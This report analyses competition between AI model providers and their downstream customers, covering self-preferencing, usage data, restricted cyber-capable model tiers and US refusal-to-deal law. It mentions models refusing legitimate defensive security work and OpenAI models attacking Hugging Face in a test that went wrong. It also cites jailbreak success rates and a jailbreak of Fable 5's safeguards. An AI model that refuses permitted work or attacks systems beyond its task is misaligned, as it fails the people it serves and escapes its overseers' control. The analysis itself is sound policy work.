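The likely cause is that *m* has two meanings. In the theory, it is price minus cost, and the demand equations make it equal to 1/(1 − s_U), which is always more than 1 and equals 2 for a company with half the market. In the calibration, *m* is 0.40, a profit margin measured as a fraction of revenue. Both meanings also appear in the appendices, where the proof uses price minus cost and the table of sources takes 0.40 from the profit margins in Alphabet's annual report and from analysts' estimates.

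This table works out both versions for a provider with half the market and 20 rivals with 2.5 percent each.

| | m = 0.40, as published | m = 2, as in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Left side of the condition | 0.084 | 0.42 |
| Right side of the condition | 0.196 | 0.204 |
| Provider's own service quality | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Rivals' service quality | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Gap | −0.11 | 0.22 |

The published margin implies that the provider serves its rivals better than itself, which the paper calls implausible for a company that runs both services on the same infrastructure. The theoretical margin puts the gap inside the reported range, and a market share of about 57 percent would give 0.27. But the paper doesn't state the market share it used for Google, so readers can't tell whether 0.27 came from this calculation.

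OpenAI's reported gap of 0.20 has the same problem. Its inputs are 0.75 for α and 0.50 for *m*, and even with a single rival the left side could not exceed 0.19. Besanson also explains that the companies' ranking depends mainly on their margins and on a score for how widely each has spread into other products. That score does not appear in the formula. Google and OpenAI may be the greatest risks, but their ranking comes from a judgment about their reach.

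In the corrected example, little of the gap comes from hurting rivals, and the rest exists because the provider serves itself so well. If the provider ignored the users it could capture from rivals, it would give those rivals service of 0.194. Taking those users into account lowers that to 0.184, or by about 5 percent.

The result also depends heavily on η. In the corrected example, the gap disappears once η reaches about 2.2, meaning that a 1 percent drop in quality drives away 2.2 percent of rivals. Besanson uses 0.5 and considers values up to 0.8. η combines developers that close, developers that move to another provider, and developers that send only part of their traffic elsewhere. It could be well above 0.8 for apps that can change models in an afternoon, and low for a product that took a year to tune.

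Besanson uses the calibration to estimate that society loses about $66 billion a year, within a range of $35 billion to $95 billion. The estimate assumes that the unequal service already exists, and multiplies the number of users by a harm per person that the paper describes as a judgment. The largest entry in the table, $45 billion for Google, doesn't match its inputs, because five billion users losing $12 each would lose $60 billion. The paper calls these numbers illustrations, and they should not influence a decision about regulation. The signs in the formula are more useful because they show which facts to look for: a profitable application, cheap access, and developers who would find it hard to leave.

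### Open early, closed late

A provider may treat developers well until they depend on it. Besanson and Celani call this pattern "open early, closed late," a phrase taken from remarks by Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In their formal version, developers spend money in the first period to build on the provider's model and would face a switching cost in the second. If that cost is high enough, the provider offers equal service at first, then lowers it until developers are indifferent between staying and leaving.

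A developer that would earn $1 million over the next year with another provider's model, but would have to spend $600,000 to move, would gain only $400,000 by switching. Its current provider can therefore let the service decline until the developer earns only $400,000 without giving it a reason to leave. A developer that foresees this may pay for a second model from the start, or may never build a product that would have been worth building. Besanson states this result without proof, but it follows the same logic as the markup calculation earlier in this report.

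The strategy works best in a market that has stopped growing. While many new developers are still choosing a provider, a company that mistreats its existing customers risks losing these developers, at least if they hear about it. The complaints about Claude in spring 2026 fit the pattern, but they also fit several innocent explanations.

### When integration makes the product better

Users can also benefit when one company owns both a model and an application. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, said it bought the model company MosaicML in 2023 to help businesses build AI applications. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines when such combinations are worthwhile.

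In their model, one provider sells one developer access to a foundation model, which the developer works to adapt to its product. In the second period, a new provider offers another foundation model at a low fee. The developer has learned from experience how to adapt the old one cheaply, but this experience does not carry over to the new one. The developer can still reuse any tools and technical information the old provider has made public, which makes the new one easier to adopt.

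While the developer and the model provider are separate companies, the developer pays the provider a fee each time someone uses its product. If a unit of use brings in $5 and the fee is $2.50, the developer gets only half the benefit of any improvement, so it makes too few improvements. A merger removes the fee, which doubles the application's quality in the first period under the numbers Xu and colleagues use in their figures.

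The merger also commits the application to one model. If the developer would otherwise have switched to the new model, its users miss out on a better product. With the same numbers and no learning from experience, second-period quality is less than half of what it would have been without the merger.

In the economic model with those numbers, the two companies profit from merging if experience with one foundation model cuts the merged firm's cost of reaching a given quality by more than about 44 percent, but users gain only if it cuts that cost by more than about 52 percent. If the reduction falls between those figures, the companies would choose to merge even though the merger would leave their users worse off.

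A coding agent that its maker has tuned to one model for a year is a better candidate for integration than a translation app that works with any model. Integration is less attractive when the best model changes often, because the freedom to switch is then more valuable. But owners can keep that freedom. Copilot offers several companies' models, and so does Cursor under SpaceX. In an extension of their analysis, Xu and colleagues let the merged company use the rival's model for part of its work, which reduces any loss from the merger.

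Neither model covers the whole problem. Xu and colleagues model only one application, so the merged company has no downstream rival to harm. Besanson models only one provider and uses a single number, η, to represent developers' ability to respond to bad service by switching to another model. A provider that buys a coding tool may improve it, but may also have a new reason to neglect the other tools that use its model. A competition authority would need to estimate both effects.

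### Measuring service to rivals

A provider's own product may run faster for good reasons. Besanson and Celani note that it can run in the same data center as the model, share stored results with it, and send requests through fewer network connections. The provider can also train the model and design the product together. Efficiency is a weaker excuse if the provider could offer an outside developer the same arrangement at little cost but refuses.

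Besanson wrote in April 2026 that no public data systematically measured the difference between providers' own products and their APIs, and found no public evidence that Anthropic favored Claude Code over tools that buy the same models. One known difference was to Claude Code's disadvantage, since Anthropic said the changes that made it worse in spring 2026 did not affect the API.

The matched requests that Besanson proposed for the complaints about Claude would measure such differences directly. Auditors would send the same request through the product and the API, with the same files and tools, and record how long each answer took, whether the request failed or hit a limit, and how much text the model could actually use. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating if the API is more than 15 percent worse than the product over a week, either in how often it refuses requests for lack of quota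 or in how long its slowest requests take, and the provider has no documented reason.

Suppose 95 percent of requests finish within 8 seconds in the provider's own product and within 10 seconds over the API. The API is 25 percent slower, which is enough to investigate. If tests show that one of those seconds comes from the longer network route, subtracting it leaves a difference of 12.5 percent, which is below the threshold, so the choice of what to subtract can decide the outcome.

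That choice is difficult because the product adds hidden instructions, searches, stored results and tools to the model, and API customers may not have these. Besanson would have auditors make the instructions and searches equivalent but leave in differences that may themselves be discriminatory, such as better access to tools. Neither version is wrong, but a provider and its rivals would argue over whether to equalize each feature.

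Auditors could more simply compare two customers of similar size that use the same API, a coding tool that competes with the provider and a customer that doesn't. Shared data centers and hidden instructions could not explain a difference in the service they receive. The auditors should measure the two companies' real traffic, because a provider that recognized a test account could give it unusually good service. This comparison leaves out the provider's own product, so it would miss a provider that treats every API customer worse than that product.

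### What providers learn from their customers

A provider learns something about a customer's business from every API request. The prompt may contain instructions that took the developer two years to refine. Even without reading prompts, the provider knows how much each account uses, how fast that use is growing and which features it relies on. If spending by companies that process insurance claims tripled in six months, the provider would learn that this was a good market before most investors did.

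Amazon also competes with companies that sell through its site. A 2018 study by Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu found that Amazon was more likely to start selling products that were already successful for outside sellers there. The study used public information from Amazon's pages, so it doesn't show that Amazon used private sales data. A model provider's usage records are private, so they give it a larger advantage over other companies in deciding which products to build than public data would.

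Contracts can limit the data a provider keeps, but even GitHub had to accept an exception for Claude Fable 5's safety checks. A developer has to trust that the provider's safety staff don't share what they see with the people who plan its products. Providers also need usage records to bill customers, find abuse and decide how many chips to buy, so a ban on collecting them would be impractical.

The best official evidence on this worry concerns the layer below, where cloud providers supply model developers. The FTC's staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It drew on confidential documents that the five companies supplied up to September 2024. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8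 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

In return for their investments, the cloud companies received shares in the model providers, rights to some of their revenue, and varying rights to consultation or exclusivity. The model providers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The agreements also gave the cloud companies information that competitors may not have, including how the providers develop their models, their finances, and their customer usage and revenue numbers. FTC staff warned that a cloud company could use this information to build products that compete with its partner's. All three cloud companies develop their own AI models and products, according to an FTC post on the study.

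This shows that the information reached companies with a reason to use it, but not that any of them did. The FTC staff described competing products as a possibility to watch and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, put it more strongly, saying that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and reveal information that undermines fair competition. *Cloud and Competition Policy*, an August 2025 commentary from the law firm Troutman, described the study's significance as uncertain under the Trump administration.

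The study also did not cover application developers, whose position may be weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic could negotiate over what their investors would see, but a startup on standard API terms usually cannot negotiate over what its provider sees. If the provider later releases a similar product, the startup will find it hard to prove copying, because good ideas for AI applications are often obvious to several companies at once. The provider's internal records would show whether its product team had looked at the startup's usage before deciding to build.

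## Restricted access to the strongest models

A provider can also compete with its customers by keeping its best model from them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both created restricted tiers of stronger models that only selected customers may use. They said these models had become dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. But restrictions that keep criminals from using the models can also shut out the provider's competitors.

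### How providers control risky uses

A provider that offers a model through an API can control its use at several points. Before selling access, it can check a customer's identity and make the customer accept a use policy. When a request arrives, the provider can decline it or send it to a weaker model, as Anthropic has done with some requests since launching Claude Fable 5. Later, it can search stored conversations for signs of misuse and close accounts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers high-risk.

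Vetted programs relax these limits for people whose work requires it. OpenAI's program, Daybreak, checks applicants' identities, makes them sign legal statements about their work, and requires individuals to log in with a hardware security key. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or writing a chain of exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in). The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent. Daybreak's lower tier, Blue, removes the filters around the model, but completion rose only to 2.0 percent because OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only in the Red tier, completed 95.0 percent. A company that tests networks by attacking them therefore needs Red, while Blue helps with defensive work such as analyzing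 malicious software.

All of these controls stop working once a model's maker releases its weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without filters, train it to stop refusing, and keep every conversation private. The maker cannot close an account or recall the copy.

Restrictions on closed models therefore work only until open-weight models catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed models in cybersecurity. It later measured a smaller gap but warned that this gap didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match the newest closed ones.

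### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

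Project Glasswing gave the model to organizations that could repair such flaws. The 11 launch partners were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom; the security and networking companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software. Access was by invitation only, according to documentation quoted by the vendor WaveSpeedAI.

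Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also promised a public report within 90 days. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but said it wanted to offer models of that class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

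In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organizations where an attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months.

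Outside evidence supports part of Anthropic's case. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, mostly because of its ability to write exploits. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some early comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

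Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 organizations recorded serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate, but this may be because the credits paid for more searching. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real.

This suggests that the restriction held back attackers more than defenders. Attackers need working exploits, and Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at producing them. Defenders without Mythos Preview could get much of the benefit from older models when looking for flaws, but they had to spend more time sorting real flaws from false alarms and deciding which to repair first.

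### From invitation to application

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing. Fable 5 blocked cybersecurity work that could serve either attack or defense, and many users complained that the blocks were too broad. Selected partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions.

Three days later, the US government used export control powers to forbid any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic believed the concern was a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also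 find.

Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations with the government's approval, and it has sold newer Fable models to the public since September. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. The order exposed companies outside the United States to a risk that no contract with Anthropic could remove.

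In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to applications from security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers.

| Tier | Work covered | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
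| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

The US government helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access. Approval for any tier covers only an organization's own security work. A company that wants to serve customers needs separate approval for each product, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly.

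The restriction has also become narrower. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, which vetted customers get with looser safeguards under the Mythos name. Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on several programming tests, but from April 7 to June 9 most makers of coding tools couldn't use it because it was also dangerous at hacking. They can now buy the programming abilities without the hacking ones.

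### OpenAI's rules for Astra

OpenAI warned in August 2026 that it could not rule out rating Astra "Critical", the highest cybersecurity risk level in its safety policy. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later with extra safeguards, but limited the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government and that OpenAI declined to name the organizations in it. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue.

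The British institute has since confirmed that these abilities are dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that security specialists had reviewed, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault stopped its last run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

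The institute had switched off the safeguards, so the test supports OpenAI's reason for restricting Astra but cannot show how well the restrictions work. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is why OpenAI also uses filters and monitors accounts.

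One of Astra's safeguards puts other companies' products at a disadvantage. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorized actions and can pause a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but over the API the task stops. A customer of an independent coding tool could therefore lose an hour of work to a false alarm that a Codex user could dismiss. OpenAI could reduce this difference by letting approved developers offer their own users the same review.

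### What exclusion costs

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Glasswing had about 200 participants at the time.

Defenders can also have access to a model that refuses to help them. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that went wrong. Forlini reported that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defense, but they refused. It then turned to an open-weight Chinese model. Many other defenders were also often refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

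Companies with access get a head start over those without it. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner that sells security software, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks. It is also an OpenAI Daybreak partner, along with CrowdStrike, Cisco, IBM and the consulting firms Accenture, EY, KPMG and PwC. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that these partners can use the models to serve customers without giving them direct access. A hospital that wants this level of protection may therefore have to hire one of the partners, even if a small local firm knows the hospital's systems better.

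Small firms can apply to both companies' programs. OpenAI admits applicants to its partner program if it considers their work "a good fit". Anthropic admits a testing firm to its Red Team tier if the firm has a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and document recent work. These requirements are sensible ways to keep out criminals posing as security companies, but they also exclude some honest startups.

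Companies without access to Mythos Preview still get some of its benefits. The maintainers of OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and FFmpeg, a widely used video program, fixed flaws that the model had found. Everyone who installs the updates is safer, including the partners' competitors.

Other governments were also at a disadvantage. All 11 launch partners were American. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that companies and governments around the world were "clamoring" for access by May. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly received access in the June expansion, two months after the first partners. A foreign company that runs a power grid can now apply for Anthropic's highest tier, but the US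 government will take part in the review.

Restrictions also make it harder for outsiders to check a provider's claims. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes an expert who thought Mythos "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate it. Epoch AI had to rely on public evidence, whereas the AI Security Institute, as a trusted partner, can test models with their filters off. But the institute's access depends on the companies whose models it evaluates.

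Anthropic listed safety testers among its priorities for expanding Glasswing after June, but its three tiers are for work on software and networks, not research on the model itself. A university group studying whether Mythos hides its intentions fits none of them, though it may need the looser safeguards as much as a security company does. Providers could offer such researchers a separate tier, with secure facilities and a guarantee that they would not lose access because of critical results.

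### An index of exclusion

Besanson proposes measuring how much a restricted tier could harm competition by multiplying two numbers. The first, τ, is the capability gap between the restricted model and the best one on general sale, as a share of the restricted model's capability. If the restricted model scores 80 on a test and the public one scores 60, τ is 0.25. The second, κ, is the share of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model.

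For Glasswing in April, Besanson put τ between 0.25 and 0.40 and κ at 0.95, which gives an index between 0.24 and 0.38, above the proposed trigger of 0.2. A score above the trigger counts against a provider only if the provider has not been transparent enough about the restriction. A regulator would also have to find that developers depend on the provider, compete with its products, and would struggle to leave.

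| Situation | τ | κ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, April 2026, as Besanson estimated it | 0.25–0.40 | 0.95 | 0.24–0.38 |
| The same with half as many customers excluded | 0.25–0.40 | 0.475 | 0.12–0.19 |
| The same with 200 of 300,000 customers admitted | 0.25–0.40 | 0.999 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Mythos 5.2 against Opus 5.5 without safeguards, κ unchanged | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

Halving the excluded share, κ, would bring Glasswing below the trigger, but Anthropic would have to admit more than half of its customers. Besanson's own figures of about 12 partners and more than 300,000 business customers give a κ above 0.9999, not 0.95. At 0.95, about 15,000 customers would have access. Adding 150 well-chosen organizations, as Anthropic did in June, therefore hardly changes the index.

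The capability gap, τ, is also hard to measure. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards off, so τ was 0.11. The gap can be much larger with safeguards on. OpenAI's completion rates of 95.0 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber and 1.5 percent for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol give a τ of 0.98, although the standard model did better on two of OpenAI's other security tests. A regulator would have to decide whether τ should measure what a model can do or what it will do for an ordinary customer.

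A more basic problem is that κ gives excluding a rival the same weight as excluding any other customer. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, five of which compete with it, and τ is 0.40. Excluding only those five is far more suspicious than admitting only 50 customers, including all five competitors, but the index is 0.002 for the first policy and 0.38 for the second.

Besanson's proof defines κ as the share of rival applications without the better model, which is closer to what a competition authority needs to know. The estimate for Glasswing uses all paying customers instead. Reporting the excluded share separately for rivals and for other customers with a similar need would be more informative. If a provider had excluded 60 percent of rival security companies but only 10 percent of comparable companies that didn't compete with it, it would need to explain the difference.

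Even with this correction, the index would not measure the harm a restriction prevents. Besanson recognizes that limiting access can benefit society even if it weakens competition.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A provider can restrict a model for both safety and competitive reasons. Outsiders cannot observe its motives directly, but they can check whether the restriction is designed as a safety measure would be. Besanson would presume a restricted tier legitimate if the provider publishes its reasons in advance, admits everyone with a comparable need, including competitors, and publishes the technical conditions for wider release. The provider's own products should also face the same limits, because a model that is too dangerous for a rival's product is probably too dangerous for a similar product from the provider.

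| Test | Project Glasswing | Astra's advanced cybersecurity features | OpenAI's notice to Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the reasons public beforehand? | On launch day, but some partners already had access | Yes | The danger of Astra, yes; the objection to SpaceX, only on the day |
| Did rivals with equal need get access? | Google and Microsoft did; OpenAI was not a named partner | Testers' names are secret | No |
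| Did the provider's own products face the same limits? | At first, but not in August | Not clear | No, Codex had Astra |
| Was there a route to release? | Yes, without dates or measurable conditions | Yes, through Daybreak | No |

Besanson found in April that Glasswing met the three proposed conditions. That was a fair reading of the launch, though generous about how Anthropic treated rivals. By the standard Anthropic used in June, OpenAI had a strong claim to access, since an attack on ChatGPT could affect its 900 million weekly users. OpenAI may have been among the participants Anthropic did not name. Google and Microsoft are significant competitors, and a company trying mainly to hold back its rivals would have been unlikely to give them its best model first. The release of Fable 5 within nine weeks is further evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about safety.

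Anthropic did less well once Mythos became part of a product. On August 21, it let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 in Claude Security, while other companies were still waiting to use the model in their security tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific result, such as a suggested fix, and cannot prompt the model. But that argument applies equally to a competitor's tool with the same design. Anthropic may have needed time to check its partners' protections against abuse, which would be a reasonable cause for a delay of a few weeks, but a long delay would look more like an advantage for its own product.

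OpenAI's restriction on Astra's cybersecurity features meets the first test well. But the testers' names are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI turned away competitors. If publishing the names would make those organizations targets, OpenAI could show a confidential list to an independent auditor.

OpenAI's notice to Cursor is harder to defend as a safety measure. OpenAI said it had "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra, and that it relied on custom contracts to make large integrations safe. But it was about to sell Astra to the public and offer it in Codex, while withholding it from Cursor even for ordinary programming. OpenAI did not identify any dangerous use of Cursor in the notice or explain what SpaceX could do to keep access.

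OpenAI's main reason was that it didn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, and these tests don't suit that kind of objection. A provider may treat a customer that has broken a contract differently from one that hasn't, but it should have to show evidence of the breach, explain why closer monitoring or narrower access would not be enough, and say what the customer must do to regain access to the model.

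## Essential facilities and refusal to deal in US law

US law generally lets a company choose whom it does business with, without having to explain a refusal. The Supreme Court called this a "long recognized right" in 1919, in a case about the soap maker Colgate. A company can usually turn a rival away simply because it is a rival. A developer that loses access to a model therefore has to show that its case falls under an exception.

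The exceptions come from the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute. Section 1 forbids companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 forbids monopolizing a market, which means gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means; merely having one is legal. Refusing to supply a rival occasionally counts as improper. Some lower courts also recognize a doctrine for essential facilities, which are inputs that a monopolist controls and that rivals need but cannot practicably reproduce.

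### Reasons for the freedom to refuse

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), Justice Antonin Scalia gave three reasons for keeping the exceptions to a company's right to refuse to deal narrow. A company that must share its advantage has less reason to invest in it, and its rivals have less reason to build their own. A court that orders sharing has to set the price, quantity and other terms, which judges do badly. Forced negotiations also give competitors a chance to collude.

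The argument about investment is serious for foundation models because providers spend huge sums on training before they earn anything. The argument about prices is weaker than it was for telephone networks, since model providers already publish a price per token and a court could order them to sell at that price. But the court would still have to decide what rate limit a rival should get during a chip shortage and whether the rival was entitled to the next model. The risk of collusion is small when a startup buys at list price, but larger when OpenAI and SpaceX, which both make models, negotiate over supply.

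### Rivals who refuse together

The essential facilities doctrine is usually traced to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912). Twenty-four railroads met at St. Louis, but none ran through it, because the Mississippi River and the surrounding hills made it impractical for each to have its own entrance. At first, a ferry company and two bridges, all independent and each with its own connecting tracks, linked the two banks. Between 1889 and 1902, a company set up by a group of railroads and the financier Jay Gould took over all three. By the time of the lawsuit, 14 railroads owned the company, and each could veto the admission of another railroad.

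The Court accepted that a single system could serve the city better than three. It objected to control by only some of the railroads that had to use the system. The other railroads apparently paid the same charges as the owners, but they had no enforceable right to do so. The Court told the owners to admit any railroad to joint ownership on fair terms, and to let railroads that declined ownership use the system on nearly equal terms. If the owners failed to agree on such a plan, the lower court was to break up the combination.

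*Associated Press v. United States* (1945) concerned access to news as an input. More than 1,200 newspapers belonged to the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative whose rules barred members from selling news to nonmembers. The board could admit a newspaper for free if it didn't compete with a member. If a member objected to a competitor's application, the competitor needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay 10 percent of everything AP had collected since October 1900 from members in the competitor's field.

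The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Associated Press's rules were illegal because its members had combined to hold back their competitors, even though other agencies sold news and some newspapers managed without AP. A newspaper shut out by an agreement among its rivals therefore didn't have to show that AP's news was indispensable. The Court also approved an order requiring AP to supply members' competitors without discrimination.

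Lawyers often cite both cases in disputes over a single company's refusal to deal, but Scalia pointed out in *Trinko* that they concerned companies acting together. Joint refusals are a greater threat to competition and are easier to remedy, because a court can order the group to admit the outsider on equal terms.

Access rules that AI companies adopt together would be easier to challenge under antitrust law than rules one company adopts alone. Suppose the leading providers agreed to sell their most dangerous models only to customers on a shared list, and each could veto a name. A security startup kept off the list would have a much better case than one turned away by a single provider. The providers could defend the list as a safety measure, but not by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, who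 said that price competition would lead to unsafe construction. The list would be easier to defend if it had published admission criteria, equal terms and an independent appeal, and if competitors had no veto.

### Companies that refuse alone

In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court applied Section 2 to a power company's refusal to deal. Otter Tail sold electricity to households and businesses in 465 of the 510 towns in its service area in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its local franchises expired, several towns voted to run their own systems. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other suppliers to them over its lines. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, while Hankinson gave up and renewed Otter Tail's franchise.

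The Court held, by four votes to three, that Otter Tail had illegally used its control of the lines to keep its retail monopoly, and upheld an order requiring it to sell and carry power. Otter Tail had predicted that sharing would erode its system, but the trial court found no evidence for this. The decision gave the towns only a limited right to power. Federal electricity law barred regulators from making a utility build more generating capacity or supply others at the expense of adequate service to its own customers. A foundation model provider short of chips would want similar limits on any duty to supply developers.

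The telephone company MCI won a larger case against AT&T, which then controlled most local telephone networks. MCI was building its own long-distance network but could not reach customers without AT&T's local lines. AT&T refused some of the connections, and in April 1974, the day after winning an appeal, it ordered its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice. A jury awarded MCI $600 million, which the trial court tripled to $1.8 billion, as antitrust law requires. In *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983), the Seventh Circuit upheld several of the jury's findings, including those about the local connections and the disconnections, but ordered a new trial on damages.

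The appeals court used a test with four elements:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI also wanted to connect its customers to AT&T's long-distance lines in cities that its own network didn't reach, but it lost on this point. The Seventh Circuit held that MCI hadn't shown these lines to be essential, since building such lines was MCI's main business. An AI company that trains its own models and also wants access to a competitor's could face the same objection.

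*Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985) concerned a refusal to continue an existing arrangement. Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket to all four. Aspen Skiing demanded a bigger share of the revenue, then ended the joint ticket, and Highlands's market share declined steadily. Highlands tried to create a replacement and in effect offered to buy Aspen Skiing's tickets at full retail price, but Aspen Skiing refused. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands. Giving up profitable sales suggested that Aspen Skiing was accepting a short-term loss to weaken its rival in the long term.

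*Trinko* narrowed this exception. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to lease parts of its local network to rivals, including AT&T. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T complained that Verizon put its own customers' orders first and filled its rivals' orders late or not at all. Regulators had already acted, and Verizon had paid $3 million to the US Treasury and owed $10 million to its competitors.

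The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim and placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so its reluctance to share did not show that it was sacrificing profits. It also didn't sell those parts of the network to the public, whereas the ski company and Otter Tail had refused to sell rivals something they already sold to others. The Court said it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it. The doctrine would not have helped the plaintiff anyway, because regulators could already order Verizon to provide access.

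*Trinko* is the closest of these cases to a complaint that a provider serves its own coding tool faster than its rivals' tools. The Court doubted that judges could handle the day-to-day supervision of a duty to serve rivals. Its decision also gives providers an awkward incentive to withhold access, because one that never lets outsiders use a model is safer from a lawsuit than one that sells them access for two years and then stops.

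### Facebook's withdrawal of API access

The closest modern parallel to a model cut-off is Facebook's treatment of app developers. Facebook let outside apps use its APIs, for example to help people find their friends, but between 2011 and 2018 its rules barred apps that duplicated its main features. In January 2013 it cut off Vine, a video app that Twitter had just launched. In December 2020 the FTC and 46 states sued the company, now called Meta, over this conduct and its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

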